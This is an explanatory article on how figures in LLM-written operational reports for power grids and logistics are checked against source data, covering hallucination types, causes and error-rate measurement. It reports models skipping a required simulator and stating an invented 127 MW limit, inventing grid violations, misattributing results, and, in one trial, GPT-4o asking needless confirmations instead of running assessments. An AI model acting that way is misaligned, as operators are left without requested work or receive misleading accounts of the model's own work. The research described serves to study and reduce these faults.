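# Factual grounding of LLM-generated operational reports: how figures are checked against source data

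## What are LLM-written operational reports, and what makes a figure in one grounded?

An operational report is a briefing, summary or set of instructions that supports a decision or action in running something, such as a power grid, a chain of warehouses or a hospital ward. Until recently, people wrote most of these reports from tables, logs and calculation results, or had software fill in a fixed template. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of them. The model receives data and returns a few paragraphs that can be read in a minute.

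That person mostly wants the figures from the paragraphs. A figure is any number in the text, such as an output in megawatts, a time, a count, a percentage or a total. It is grounded if the source data support it. Ungrounded figures are hard to spot. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model writes right and wrong numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot tell them apart without running the calculation again.

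### From data to reader

The chain begins with a program that produces the data. This may be a database, a simulator, or a solver, which is software that finds the answer to a mathematical problem such as how power will flow through a network. The program outputs structured data, which means values in named fields, as in a spreadsheet. Each entry is a source record, which gives a value together with the thing it describes, the quantity, the unit and the time, such as "Unit B, output, 85 MW, from 06:00".

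A language model then turns some of these records into text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a long number may take up several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens, the formula that Rojas and colleagues set out comes to

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

where the upright bar means "given". The source records sit among the preceding tokens, so they can make the right figure very likely. Nothing in the formula makes it certain, and nothing in it enforces arithmetic or the laws of physics.

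After the model writes its draft, the text may go through a grounding check, which is any comparison with the source data by a program, a second model or a person. An error still in the text when someone reads the report and acts on it is a delivered error.

Designers of LLM systems for power grids increasingly use separate tools for the calculations. Rojas and colleagues propose that a system should report a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026) divides the work similarly for applications to connect new equipment to the grid. The model chooses and interprets the studies, solvers produce every number, and named people sign off the decisions. The model then doesn't have to do the hard arithmetic, but if it writes the solver's result into the sentence itself,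 it can still copy the number wrongly.

### Systems that work this way

OptiChat is a research system for people who depend on an optimization model but cannot read one. An optimization model describes a decision, such as how much to make at each factory, in equations, and a solver finds the cheapest or most profitable choice that satisfies all of them. In *OptiChat*, Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 24 models that had 1,264 parameters on average, and the largest had more than 25,000. A user might ask what would happen if the workforce grew to 35 people. One LLM component identifies which part of the model the question concerns, another calls a ready-made function, the solver runs again, and an "explainer" then puts the result into plain language.

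Chen and colleagues tested OptiChat on 172 questions that 29 experts had drafted with answers. It got 88.9% right with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model and the best of the four LLMs tested. For four of the five question types, an answer counted as right if the system picked the correct function and arguments. When these were correct, the researchers observed no hallucination in the explainer's account of the results. The score therefore mostly measures whether the system ran the right calculation, and the evidence that its final sentences are faithful to the results is the researchers' own observation.

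Electricity control rooms are an obvious place to try such tools. NLR's slides on eGridGPT, an assistant that combines language models with grid simulation, list 1,000 alarms an hour among the problems to solve (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). The most fully documented system in daily use belongs to the California Independent System Operator (California ISO), which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of power plants and lines send California ISO a request before they take equipment out of service. According to Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and reviewing them takes around 40 hours of analysts' time.

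In 2025 the operator began a pilot with the software company OATI. Mainzer (2025) wrote in *ISO 2025 Year in Review* that the pilot uses large language models to help manage and coordinate planned maintenance requests. The tool, Genie, consists of several agents, LLM-based programs that each handle one task. One scans requests and their free-text notes for keywords, and another looks for similar past outages. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, report-writing agents combine inputs from across the organization into nightly summaries, which staff in the transmission, reliability and generation departments can review. Operators tested the agents one at a time because AI systems can hallucinate, an OATI vice president said.

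Genie is now in production. Khuhro, a senior vice president at its vendor, OATI, writes that it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and keep final authority. This account includes volumes and times but no error rate for the nightly reports.

The same chain appears in logistics. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system for a retailer that has to move stock between distribution centres before shops run out. A solver calculates the transfers, and LLM agents turn its results into summaries, tables and graphs. Analysts want figures for single items, managers for product families, and executives for regions. Each role needs different derived figures, which are figures that have to be calculated from source records, such as a regional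 total.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

Researchers use the term hallucination for fluent text that is unfaithful to its source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a hallucination intrinsic if the source contradicts it and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The survey illustrates both kinds with a basketball report that a model wrote from a table of results.

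The table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated sentence gives their record as "18-4" in a win over the Denver Nuggets. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the table contradicts it. The sentence's other figures (the Rockets' 18 wins, the Nuggets' 10-13 record and the 108-96 score) match the table, which makes the one wrong digit easy to miss. The extrinsic example is a claim that Houston had won two straight games and six of its last seven, which the table neither confirms nor refutes.

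Extrinsic content can be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it sometimes adds useful background. Most researchers still treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source, and tolerance for it is very low in data-to-text tasks. Operational reports call for extra caution because readers will usually assume that every statement came from the data.

### One plan, six errors

Suppose a control room has this plan for tomorrow. It is invented, and small enough to check by eye.

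| Entity | Quantity | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | Output | 120 MW | from 06:00 |
| Unit B | Output | 85 MW | from 06:00 |
| Battery C | Discharge | 40 MW | 17:00 to 19:00 |
| Line L4 | Loading | 92% of its limit | 18:00 |

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a plant delivers energy. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the energy a plant delivers by running at one megawatt for one hour. Battery C discharges at 40 MW for two hours, so it delivers 40 × 2 = 80 MWh.

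A sound briefing could contain the following figures. Unit A runs at 120 MW and Unit B at 85 MW from 06:00, for a total of 205 MW. Battery C adds 40 MW from 17:00 to 19:00, or 80 MWh. Line L4 reaches 92% of its limit at 18:00. Six possible errors in such a briefing are listed below.

| Error | In the briefing | In the plan | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unit B runs at 58 MW | 85 MW | Miscopy |
| 2 | Unit A runs at 85 MW | 120 MW; the 85 MW is Unit B's | Wrong-record error |
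| 3 | Units A and B supply 215 MW together | 120 + 85 = 205 MW | Wrong derived figure |
| 4 | Battery C delivers 80 MW | 80 MWh, at a rate of 40 MW | Wrong unit |
| 5 | "Reserve is adequate" | No data on reserve | Unsupported claim |
| 6 | No mention of line L4 | L4 at 92% of its limit at 18:00 | Omission |

Error 1 is the simplest, since 58 appears nowhere in the plan. Error 2 is harder to see because 85 MW is a real value with the right unit and starting time, and only the name beside it is wrong. This is a wrong-record error, in which a real value from the data is attached to the wrong entity, time or quantity.

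*Seed-Anchored Budget-Bounded Graph Rendering for Question Answering* (2026) tested ways of answering questions about the standard data files in which grid operators describe their networks. When LLMs first extracted those files into a graph of linked components, they mixed up numeric attributes between components with similar names, which led to wrong values stated with confidence. Because the errors arose during extraction, an answer could match the graph perfectly and still be wrong about the network. The paper therefore recommends taking numbers from the original file with an ordinary parser. When a figure is said to be supported by the source data, that has to mean the original records, not a copy that a model has already reworked.

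Error 3 is difficult to check for a different reason. The plan contains neither 215 nor 205, so the absence of a derived figure from the records doesn't show whether it is correct, and someone has to redo the sum to find out.

In error 4 the number is right, but the report writes "MW" instead of "MWh". If both units hold their output into the evening, the plan provides 245 MW at 18:00. An operator who read "80 MW" and included it in the total would expect 285 MW.

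Error 5 contains no number, only a claim about reserve, the spare capacity that operators keep ready in case a plant or line fails. The plan has no record of reserve, so the claim is an extrinsic hallucination, even though it might be true. It is dangerous to act on because it states as fact something nobody has checked.

Error 6 is an omission, so the briefing contains no statement to check. Every sentence in it may be grounded, and the reader can still miss the tightest point of the day. Omissions also fall outside the definition of hallucination, which covers only text the model wrote.

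### Does it match, is it true, is it the right one?

So far the test has been whether the text matches the data, but nobody can check this later without a record of what the system read. In October 2026 an expert said in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

A figure that matches its source can also be wrong because the data are wrong or out of date. Suppose Unit B breaks down at 05:30 and nobody updates the plan. A briefing that puts it at 85 MW from 06:00 is grounded but false. Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. Speakers in the industry use the word "hallucination" more loosely. At the panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National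 Laboratory warned that stale or ungoverned data lead to hallucinations, invalid answers and possibly cascading failures. In Ji and colleagues' sense, a model that faithfully repeats an old value has not hallucinated. The error is in the data, so comparing the text with the same data cannot reveal it.

A grounded figure can still be the wrong one for the reader's question. Someone who asks how much the plan supplies at 18:00 and reads "205 MW" has the correct total for Units A and B, but that total leaves out the battery.

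Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, measured this gap in an assistant for control-room staff, tested on a model of the Greek transmission network. Their software inserts the numbers, not the language model. In all 331 test runs that ended in an answer, the data supported every number delivered. But of the 315 answers that could be scored automatically against a list of required facts, only 297 (94.3%) presented those facts. In 11 of the 18 failures, the model had picked the wrong tool or the wrong settings for it, so the software accurately reported the result of the wrong query. In the other seven, the answer listed the data tables that the model had searched instead of the table names that the search had returned.

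OptiChat's failures support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues call it a "logic error" when the system picks a component that exists in the optimization model but isn't the one the user meant, or when it translates a hypothetical into the wrong constraints. Logic errors made up 21.9% of the failures with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and 65% with o3. The stronger model, o3, was better at following the required syntax and recognizing the type of question, so most of its remaining failures came from misunderstanding what the person had asked.

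## Why does a model that has the right data write a wrong figure?

Most of o3's failures in OptiChat began with a misunderstood question. Even when a model interprets the question correctly and has the right record in its prompt (the text it receives, including any data), it may miscopy the value, take one from a neighbouring record, get a sum wrong, rely on something from its training, or make up a value that isn't in the data. Stronger models make some of these errors less often, while other errors depend mainly on how engineers build the system around the model.

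### How a model writes a number

After "Unit B runs at", a model with the invented plan above in its prompt might give the correct next token, "85", a probability of 0.98 and "120" a probability of 0.01. Software then picks one token, either at random in proportion to these probabilities or by always taking the likeliest, and adds it to the text. The model repeats the calculation for the next token, which should be "MW". Always taking the likeliest token makes the output more repeatable, but it doesn't help if that token is wrong.

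A model generates a long number in several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole figure wrong. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a proposal for checking numbers before they appear on screen, uses the example of the Philippines' GDP in 2020, which was 361,751,145,451.597 dollars.

A small chance of error on each token adds up over a report. Suppose each number takes four tokens and the model gets each token right with a probability of 0.999. The probability that a number is right is then 0.999⁴ ≈ 0.996. For a briefing with 100 such numbers, the probability that all are right is 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67, so about one briefing in three contains at least one wrong figure. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not, but it shows how a model that copies almost perfectly can still put wrong figures in many reports.

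When a program queries a database for "Unit B, output, 06:00", the database returns the value stored under exactly those labels or reports that no such record exists. A language model has no such lookup step. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that a language model predicts plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

Models learn to copy during training because ordinary text often repeats names and numbers, so reusing earlier tokens helps predict the next one. They copy through attention, which gives some earlier tokens more influence than others on the next one. If this works well, once the model has written "Unit B", the "85" beside "Unit B" in the plan has the most influence on what comes next. No later step compares the number the model wrote with the plan.

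How well a model uses its prompt depends on its design. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and must be wrong at least half the time across the two sentences. Today's models can use the whole prompt, but they still have to pick out the relevant part.

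### Miscopying and mixing up records

Error 1 in the example briefing gives Unit B's output as 58 MW instead of 85 MW. Error 2 reports Unit B's output as Unit A's. Solatorio argues that language models don't reliably reproduce values even after retrieving the right ones. In his demonstration, a data tool returned a Philippine growth rate of 5.69201612823412% for 2024, and the model wrote that growth "is projected to be 5.69%". The model rounded the value, which most readers would welcome, but it also called the value a projection, although nothing in the record marks it as one.

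In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models answer correctly from a document in the prompt. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records, first without a document and then with one that contained the answer. They then added four more documents on similar subjects for GPT-4o and Claude Opus, two leading models at the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

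| Subject | GPT-4o, no document | GPT-4o, correct document | GPT-4o, four more added | Claude Opus, correct document | Claude Opus, four more added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 57.8 | 86.3 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 71.9 |
| Sports records | 62.8 | 92.1 | 91.1 | 95.3 | 82.2 |
| News | 8.8 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 96.6 | 85.3 |
| Years | 54.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 93.5 |
| Names | 44.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 88.0 |
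| Locations | 57.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |
| All | 46.7 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 84.3 |

The extra documents lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points and Claude Opus's by almost 10. For some questions, Claude Opus gave a wrong answer from memory but the document had the right one. With one document, 5.7% of its new answers to these questions matched neither the document nor its answer from memory, and with five documents the share rose to 15.5%. These answers could be miscopied values or values from a neighbouring document, which Wu and colleagues did not count separately.

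One of GPT-4o's answers looks like a copying error. The researchers had altered a document to say that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee in 1987. GPT-4o wrote 1977, which matched neither the document nor its answer without the document, which was 1975. The experiment shows that similar material in the prompt can cause errors, but it used short passages rather than tables with thousands of rows, so it doesn't measure how often a model will misread a grid operator's long outage list.

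Researchers use the term "entity confusion" for cases where a model attaches a value to the wrong entity. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists it among the causes of text that contradicts its source. The wrong values in the grid-file study described above are an example.

A controlled experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests how a model with the right data can still write a wrong figure. Models had to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both until a final fact ruled one out. In one example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description is of a physicist and university teacher who did not formulate the theory of special relativity. Special relativity appears alongside Einstein so often in training text that a model may answer "Einstein"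 despite the "not".

Eight model configurations from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 such questions. When Hu and colleagues asked about the individual facts separately, many models that had chosen the wrong person answered correctly, so they could recall the facts but had not used them. This result applies only partly to a control-room assistant, which has the data for Units A and B in its prompt and doesn't have to recall it from training.

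### Arithmetic written as text

The model has no record to copy for the total of Units A and B (error 3). Unless it works out the sum first or calls a calculator, it predicts the answer as it would any other text.

Addition is poorly suited to writing from left to right, as a model does, because a carry can change the digits further left. People adding on paper work from right to left for this reason. In 4,997 + 5,008 = 10,005, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the last column. A model that writes the answer directly has to get the effect of that carry right before it has written any of the steps.

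Tokens make some tasks harder still. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, and the question contains everything needed to find it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as 6 and 7. The researchers point out that a model may receive the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

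Reasoning therefore helps a lot with errors of this kind. It helps less with error 4, the battery's "80 MW", where only the unit is wrong. "MW" follows numbers so often in text about power plants that a model could easily write it where it doesn't belong.

### When memory overrides the data

A model can also replace a supplied value with one it learned in training. Solatorio mentions an experiment in which a model "corrected" an altered drug dose. He credits it to another paper by the same group, but it comes from Wu and colleagues.

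In one study, researchers took 249 questions about doses from UpToDate, a reference site for doctors, and multiplied the dose in each document by factors from 0.1 to 10. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The original document gave 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
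|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o accepted the dose in the document when it was correct and when it was 50% too high. When the dose was much too low or ten times too high, the model gave its own earlier answer instead of the document's value, but that answer was also wrong.

The further the document's value was from a model's own answer, the less often the model used it. Models also used the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability. In some subjects, when that probability was 10 percentage points higher, models used the document 4.5 percentage points less often.

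Still, the six models rarely kept a wrong answer from memory when the document was right, doing so in 4.1% to 7.4% of such cases. The opposite failure was far more common. When GPT-4o's own answer was right, it adopted a wrong answer from the document 60.8% of the time.

Wu and colleagues count it as a fault when a model repeats a wrong value from a document, because they wanted to know whether models can reject bad documents. But an operational report should repeat an odd value from its source, perhaps with a warning. Values that look wrong are often the most important ones and the ones a model is most likely to "correct". Suppose the frequency on a European grid falls to 49.2 hertz. Almost every text about that grid gives 50 hertz, which makes a model more likely to write 50, but the operator urgently needs to know that the frequency is 49.2.

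However, a model can't have learned tomorrow's output at Unit B during training. The news questions are the closest comparison, since GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of them correctly without a document. With the correct document, it answered 97.1% correctly, compared with 86.3% for drug doses. This only weakly suggests that models copy new facts more faithfully than facts they already have an answer for, because the subjects differ in other ways too.

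Hu and colleagues tested a related conflict, between a learned association and a condition stated in the prompt. In one example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, DeepSeek gave 182 wrong answers (36.4%), Claude 81 (16.2%), GPT 44 (8.8%) and Gemini 18 (3.6%).

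The researchers explain such errors with a formula that compares two answers to the same prompt, a "shortcut" answer s that fits a common association and a correct answer c that fits the stated condition:

P(s | prompt) / P(c | prompt) ≳ (F_s / F_c) × (A_s / A_c)

F is how often each association occurred in training, A is how strongly it leads to its answer, and ≳ means "at least roughly". If "short distance, so walk" is much more common than "car wash, so bring the car", the right side is greater than one and the model will probably recommend walking.

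The formula holds only if the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations. This is a strong assumption, because a well-trained model should use the rest of the prompt to shift that balance. Hu and colleagues say that the error may disappear if the model has often seen the two associations together, and that they tested only the models' answers and did not observe what happens inside the networks.

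### Filling a gap, or skipping the simulator

Briefings usually have a line about reserve, so a model that has learned what briefings look like may write "Reserve is adequate" (error 5) even when it has no data on reserve.

Medical research has similar cases. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review of software that extracts data from published studies, links hallucinations to missing information and to numerical data. Some models had been trained on reports of randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. When given other kinds of studies, they filled in details that a randomized trial would have had. Some models without such training also made up numbers of participants. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) reports that GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote fluent but invented prescriptions when given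 incomplete clinical information.

A model may write a wrong figure because it didn't request the right one from a simulator it could use. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes an assistant that judges whether new equipment can connect to a power grid. A language model interprets the request, and simulation tools calculate the effects. During development, Shamseldein noticed that models trained for reasoning, notably DeepSeek-R1, occasionally answered quantitative questions without calling any tool. Asked for the largest load that one junction of a standard test network could take, DeepSeek-R1 answered about 127 MW, roughly 33 times the simulator's limit of 3.9 MW.

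He later tried to measure how often this happens with eight questions about capacity. Both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 called the right tool every time, even with the software that forces them to call it and the check that scans their answers switched off. But the system prompt still contained an instruction never to invent such values, and eight questions are too few to reliably detect an occasional fault. A model that skipped the tool one time in ten would pass all eight 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The 127 MW answer shows that the failure can happen, but nobody yet knows how often it does.

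Shamseldein also saw models fill gaps in other ways. When the user left out required details, models ran assessments with assumed values. When asked about an earlier result, they sometimes invented violations of the grid's limits instead of looking up the stored ones. In one case, a model reported a genuine number but attributed it to "historical studies", when it was a result from earlier in the same conversation.

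### Does training reward guessing?

The best-known explanation of why models guess comes from Kalai and colleagues. Their argument has one part for each stage of training.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. The researchers compare writing a correct statement with an easier task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The language model can take this test too, if a program counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

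error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and the misclassification rate is the share of test answers it gets wrong. V is the number of valid responses, and E is the number of wrong ones. δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training text, and it is usually small after pretraining.

For each person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is tiny. If the training text never mentions the birthday, the model can do little better than chance on the test. Its misclassification rate is then about one half, and the formula gives an error rate close to 100%. For facts like these, the share that appear only once in the training text sets a rough minimum for the error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear just once, the model should get at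 least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to say "I don't know". The researchers argue that most tests reward guessing instead, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit.

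Their remedy is for the question itself to state the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a model should answer only if its chance p of being right is greater than t. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, which is nine points for t = 0.9. The expected score is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 factual questions. The models were told the penalty for a wrong answer each time. When the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them.

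The birthday argument mostly doesn't apply to a model that has the plan in its prompt. No training text contains tomorrow's output at Unit B, but the model only has to copy the number beside the name. Copying is a regular pattern, and the researchers say that regular patterns such as spelling produce few errors. If a model can easily recognise a bad copy, the misclassification rate is near zero and the formula no longer predicts any errors. The theory does allow for a model that is poor at a task, which is how the researchers explain the miscounted Ds. They also warn that a search tool may not prevent mistakes of that kind.

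The argument about scoring applies better here. When the plan contains nothing on reserve, the model should say so, but one that has learned to avoid "I don't know" may write something plausible instead. This could also explain the 127 MW answer, though Shamseldein did not test that.

Other researchers have pointed out limits of the theory. *Innovation* (2026) examines the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that the 2025 paper builds on. That framework has no prompts and defines a fact as any statement that could come from the same source as the training documents, so a correct sentence about Unit B tomorrow could count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper added prompts and "I don't know" answers. Experiments by Hu and colleagues, though not a direct reply, show that models also fail when they have the relevant facts, so missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. In *Why Language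 Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The later experiment with four models tests recall from memory, so it does not test the theory on reports written from supplied data.

### What stronger models fix and what they don't

Arithmetic and counting have probably improved the most, since a reasoning model can write out its steps. Models vary widely in how well they copy and how well they attend to stated conditions. GPT-4o handled four extra documents much better than Claude Opus did, and Gemini made a tenth as many mistakes as DeepSeek on the everyday questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons.

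Conflicts between the data and the model's memory are less straightforward, because a model that has learned more facts has more chances to override the data. GPT-4 kept to the supplied document more often when the prompt told it to rely only on that document than when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment. Some fixes make a model more likely to override correct data. Wu and colleagues tried a method that compares the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the document and keeps the more probable one. It raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which GPT-4o stuck to a wrong answer despite a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. That may be acceptable for a search engine that retrieves many unreliable pages, but it makes a control-room briefing worse.

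Whether data are missing depends mostly on the system's design, since no model can copy a record it never received. Shamseldein gave his assistant 15 requests that lacked a required detail, and it handled only two correctly. He then added a fixed rule that makes the software ask for the missing detail before the model can act, and the assistant handled all 15 correctly.

However, in the full test, the assistant made the right choice on only 11 of 16 complete requests. Shamseldein blames most of the failures on this cautious rule, which sometimes led the assistant to ask for confirmations that a person would have found unnecessary. GPT-4o was even more cautious in a small trial, where it kept asking for confirmation on eight complete requests and never ran an assessment.

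Kalai and colleagues describe an extreme case of such a design, a program that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be useless for most of what people ask a language model to do. A database and a calculator can, however, do much of the work of producing the figures in a briefing.

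## How often do model drafts contain unsupported figures?

Researchers who count errors in unchecked model drafts find very different rates. For summaries of medical text alone, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of that spread comes from differences between models, but a lot comes from what the researchers chose to count.

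Control rooms have published very few counts of unsupported figures in model drafts. Mylonas and colleagues ran their Greek grid assistant without the software that inserts its numbers, but most evidence comes from sports, medicine, finance and tests using engineering questions.

### What a rate counts

Suppose a briefing has 30 figures in ten sentences, and one figure is wrong. The error rate is 3.3% per figure, 10% per sentence and 100% per report, so a vendor or a critic can quote whichever rate supports their case.

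Converting one unit into another takes an assumption. If every figure has the same chance p of being wrong and errors are independent, the share of reports with n figures that contain at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a report contains 30 figures and each independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 26% of reports would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99³⁰). At an error rate of 0.1% per figure, about 3% would. To keep 99 of every 100 reports free of errors, the model could get only about one figure in 3,000 wrong.

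Independence is doubtful because errors often share a cause. A model that misreads a table's column headings may get ten figures wrong in one report and none in the next. At an error rate of 1%, a hundred reports of 30 figures each would contain 30 wrong figures. Those errors would affect about 26 reports if they were scattered at random, but only three if they came in batches of ten. The average is 0.3 errors per report either way, so an operator can't work out from the per-figure rate alone how many reports will contain errors.

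The definition of an error matters as much as the unit. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) used a language model to judge clinical notes from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. When the judge's instructions made no allowance for clinical inference, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When they did, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Under the stricter instructions, the judge had flagged "postprandial pain" where the patient said "pain after I eat", and the generic drug name "lisinopril" where the transcript had the brand name. A similarly strict judge might also flag "the evening peak" in a briefing when the source record has "17:00 to 19:00".

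Refusals can also change a reported rate. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarize articles, counts only the articles that a model summarized. A model that refuses the hard ones may look more accurate than it is, unless the reader also checks its answer rate.

### Early counts

Many later error counts are based on the method in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020). Three paid annotators who followed basketball marked every mistake in 21 stories that neural networks had written from game statistics, and the researchers kept the majority view. The stories averaged 289 words and contained 418 errors in total, about 20 each. Of these errors, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names.

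Those systems are obsolete, so their rate of 20 errors per story should not be read as a forecast for a current model. The counting rules are still instructive because they classify some figures taken from the wrong record as wrong names, which leaves them out of the 184 wrong numbers. Suppose Lou Williams scored 14 points with 1 rebound, Solomon Hill scored 30 with 6, and the story gives Hill's numbers to Williams. An annotator could mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, so this counts as one wrong name.

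They also counted a statement as an error only if it was untrue, whether or not the data supported it. An invented next opponent would not count as an error if the guess turned out to be right. That is too lenient for a control room, which needs to catch unsupported claims even when they happen to be true. But the rule would catch a briefing that accurately repeats Unit B's planned output after the unit has broken down.

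In a later experiment, Axelsson and Skantze (2023, *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*) gave gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, sets of seven linked facts about a person and asked for a short text on each set. Seventy sets were factual. The researchers then swapped the names and dates to make 70 sets that contradicted reality and 70 about fictional people. Each row below covers 490 facts in 70 texts.

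| Facts supplied | Stated correctly | Left out | Contradicted | Texts with added content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 471 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| Counterfactual | 470 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Fictional | 468 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

The paper's rate of added content, "around 10-15%", is the share of texts that contained anything extra, such as an unfounded remark that someone was "survived by" a spouse. People sometimes misreport it as the share of content that was false. Across all three groups, 31 of 210 texts (14.8%) had additions, while the model contradicted 38 of 1,470 supplied facts (2.6%).

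The model contradicted factual data more often than fictional data, and left out fictional facts more often than factual ones. This fits the explanation that a model's memory competes with the data in its prompt, though the counts are small. The labels also depend on two people, Axelsson and Skantze, who discarded crowdworkers' answers and did the labelling themselves because the crowdworkers barely agreed about which facts were present.

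### Do larger models make fewer errors?

Two papers from the Indian Statistical Institute seem to contradict each other. Mahapatra and Garain (2024) concluded in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* that larger models generally stay closer to the data. About three months later, Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025) followed with *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, whose title alone suggests that larger models are much worse.

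The paper found the opposite. Its formula is

F(x) = C × e^(βx) + D

where x is the model's size, F is the inconsistency between text and data, and C, β and D are numbers fitted to the results. In the cases with a good fit, β lay between −1.8 and −0.6. A negative β means that inconsistency falls as the model grows, quickly at first and then hardly at all. "Exponentially" describes the shape of that curve, which the researchers were comparing with another common shape, the power law.

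Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. D is the inconsistency that remains however large the model gets, and some of it may come from mistakes by the scoring software. Mahapatra and colleagues report that the curve flattens at about 3 to 4 billion parameters. If x is in billions, which fits this, then β = −1 means that each extra billion removes 63% of the inconsistency still above D, so only 2% of it is left at 4 billion.

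| | Mahapatra and Garain | Mahapatra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 12, from the BART, T5, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 families | 19, from the Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families |
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Data | Five sets of short texts written from data | The same five |
| Scoring | Four automatic metrics and some human assessment | Four automatic metrics, three of them the same |
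| Main result | Larger is generally more consistent | Larger is more consistent, up to a point |

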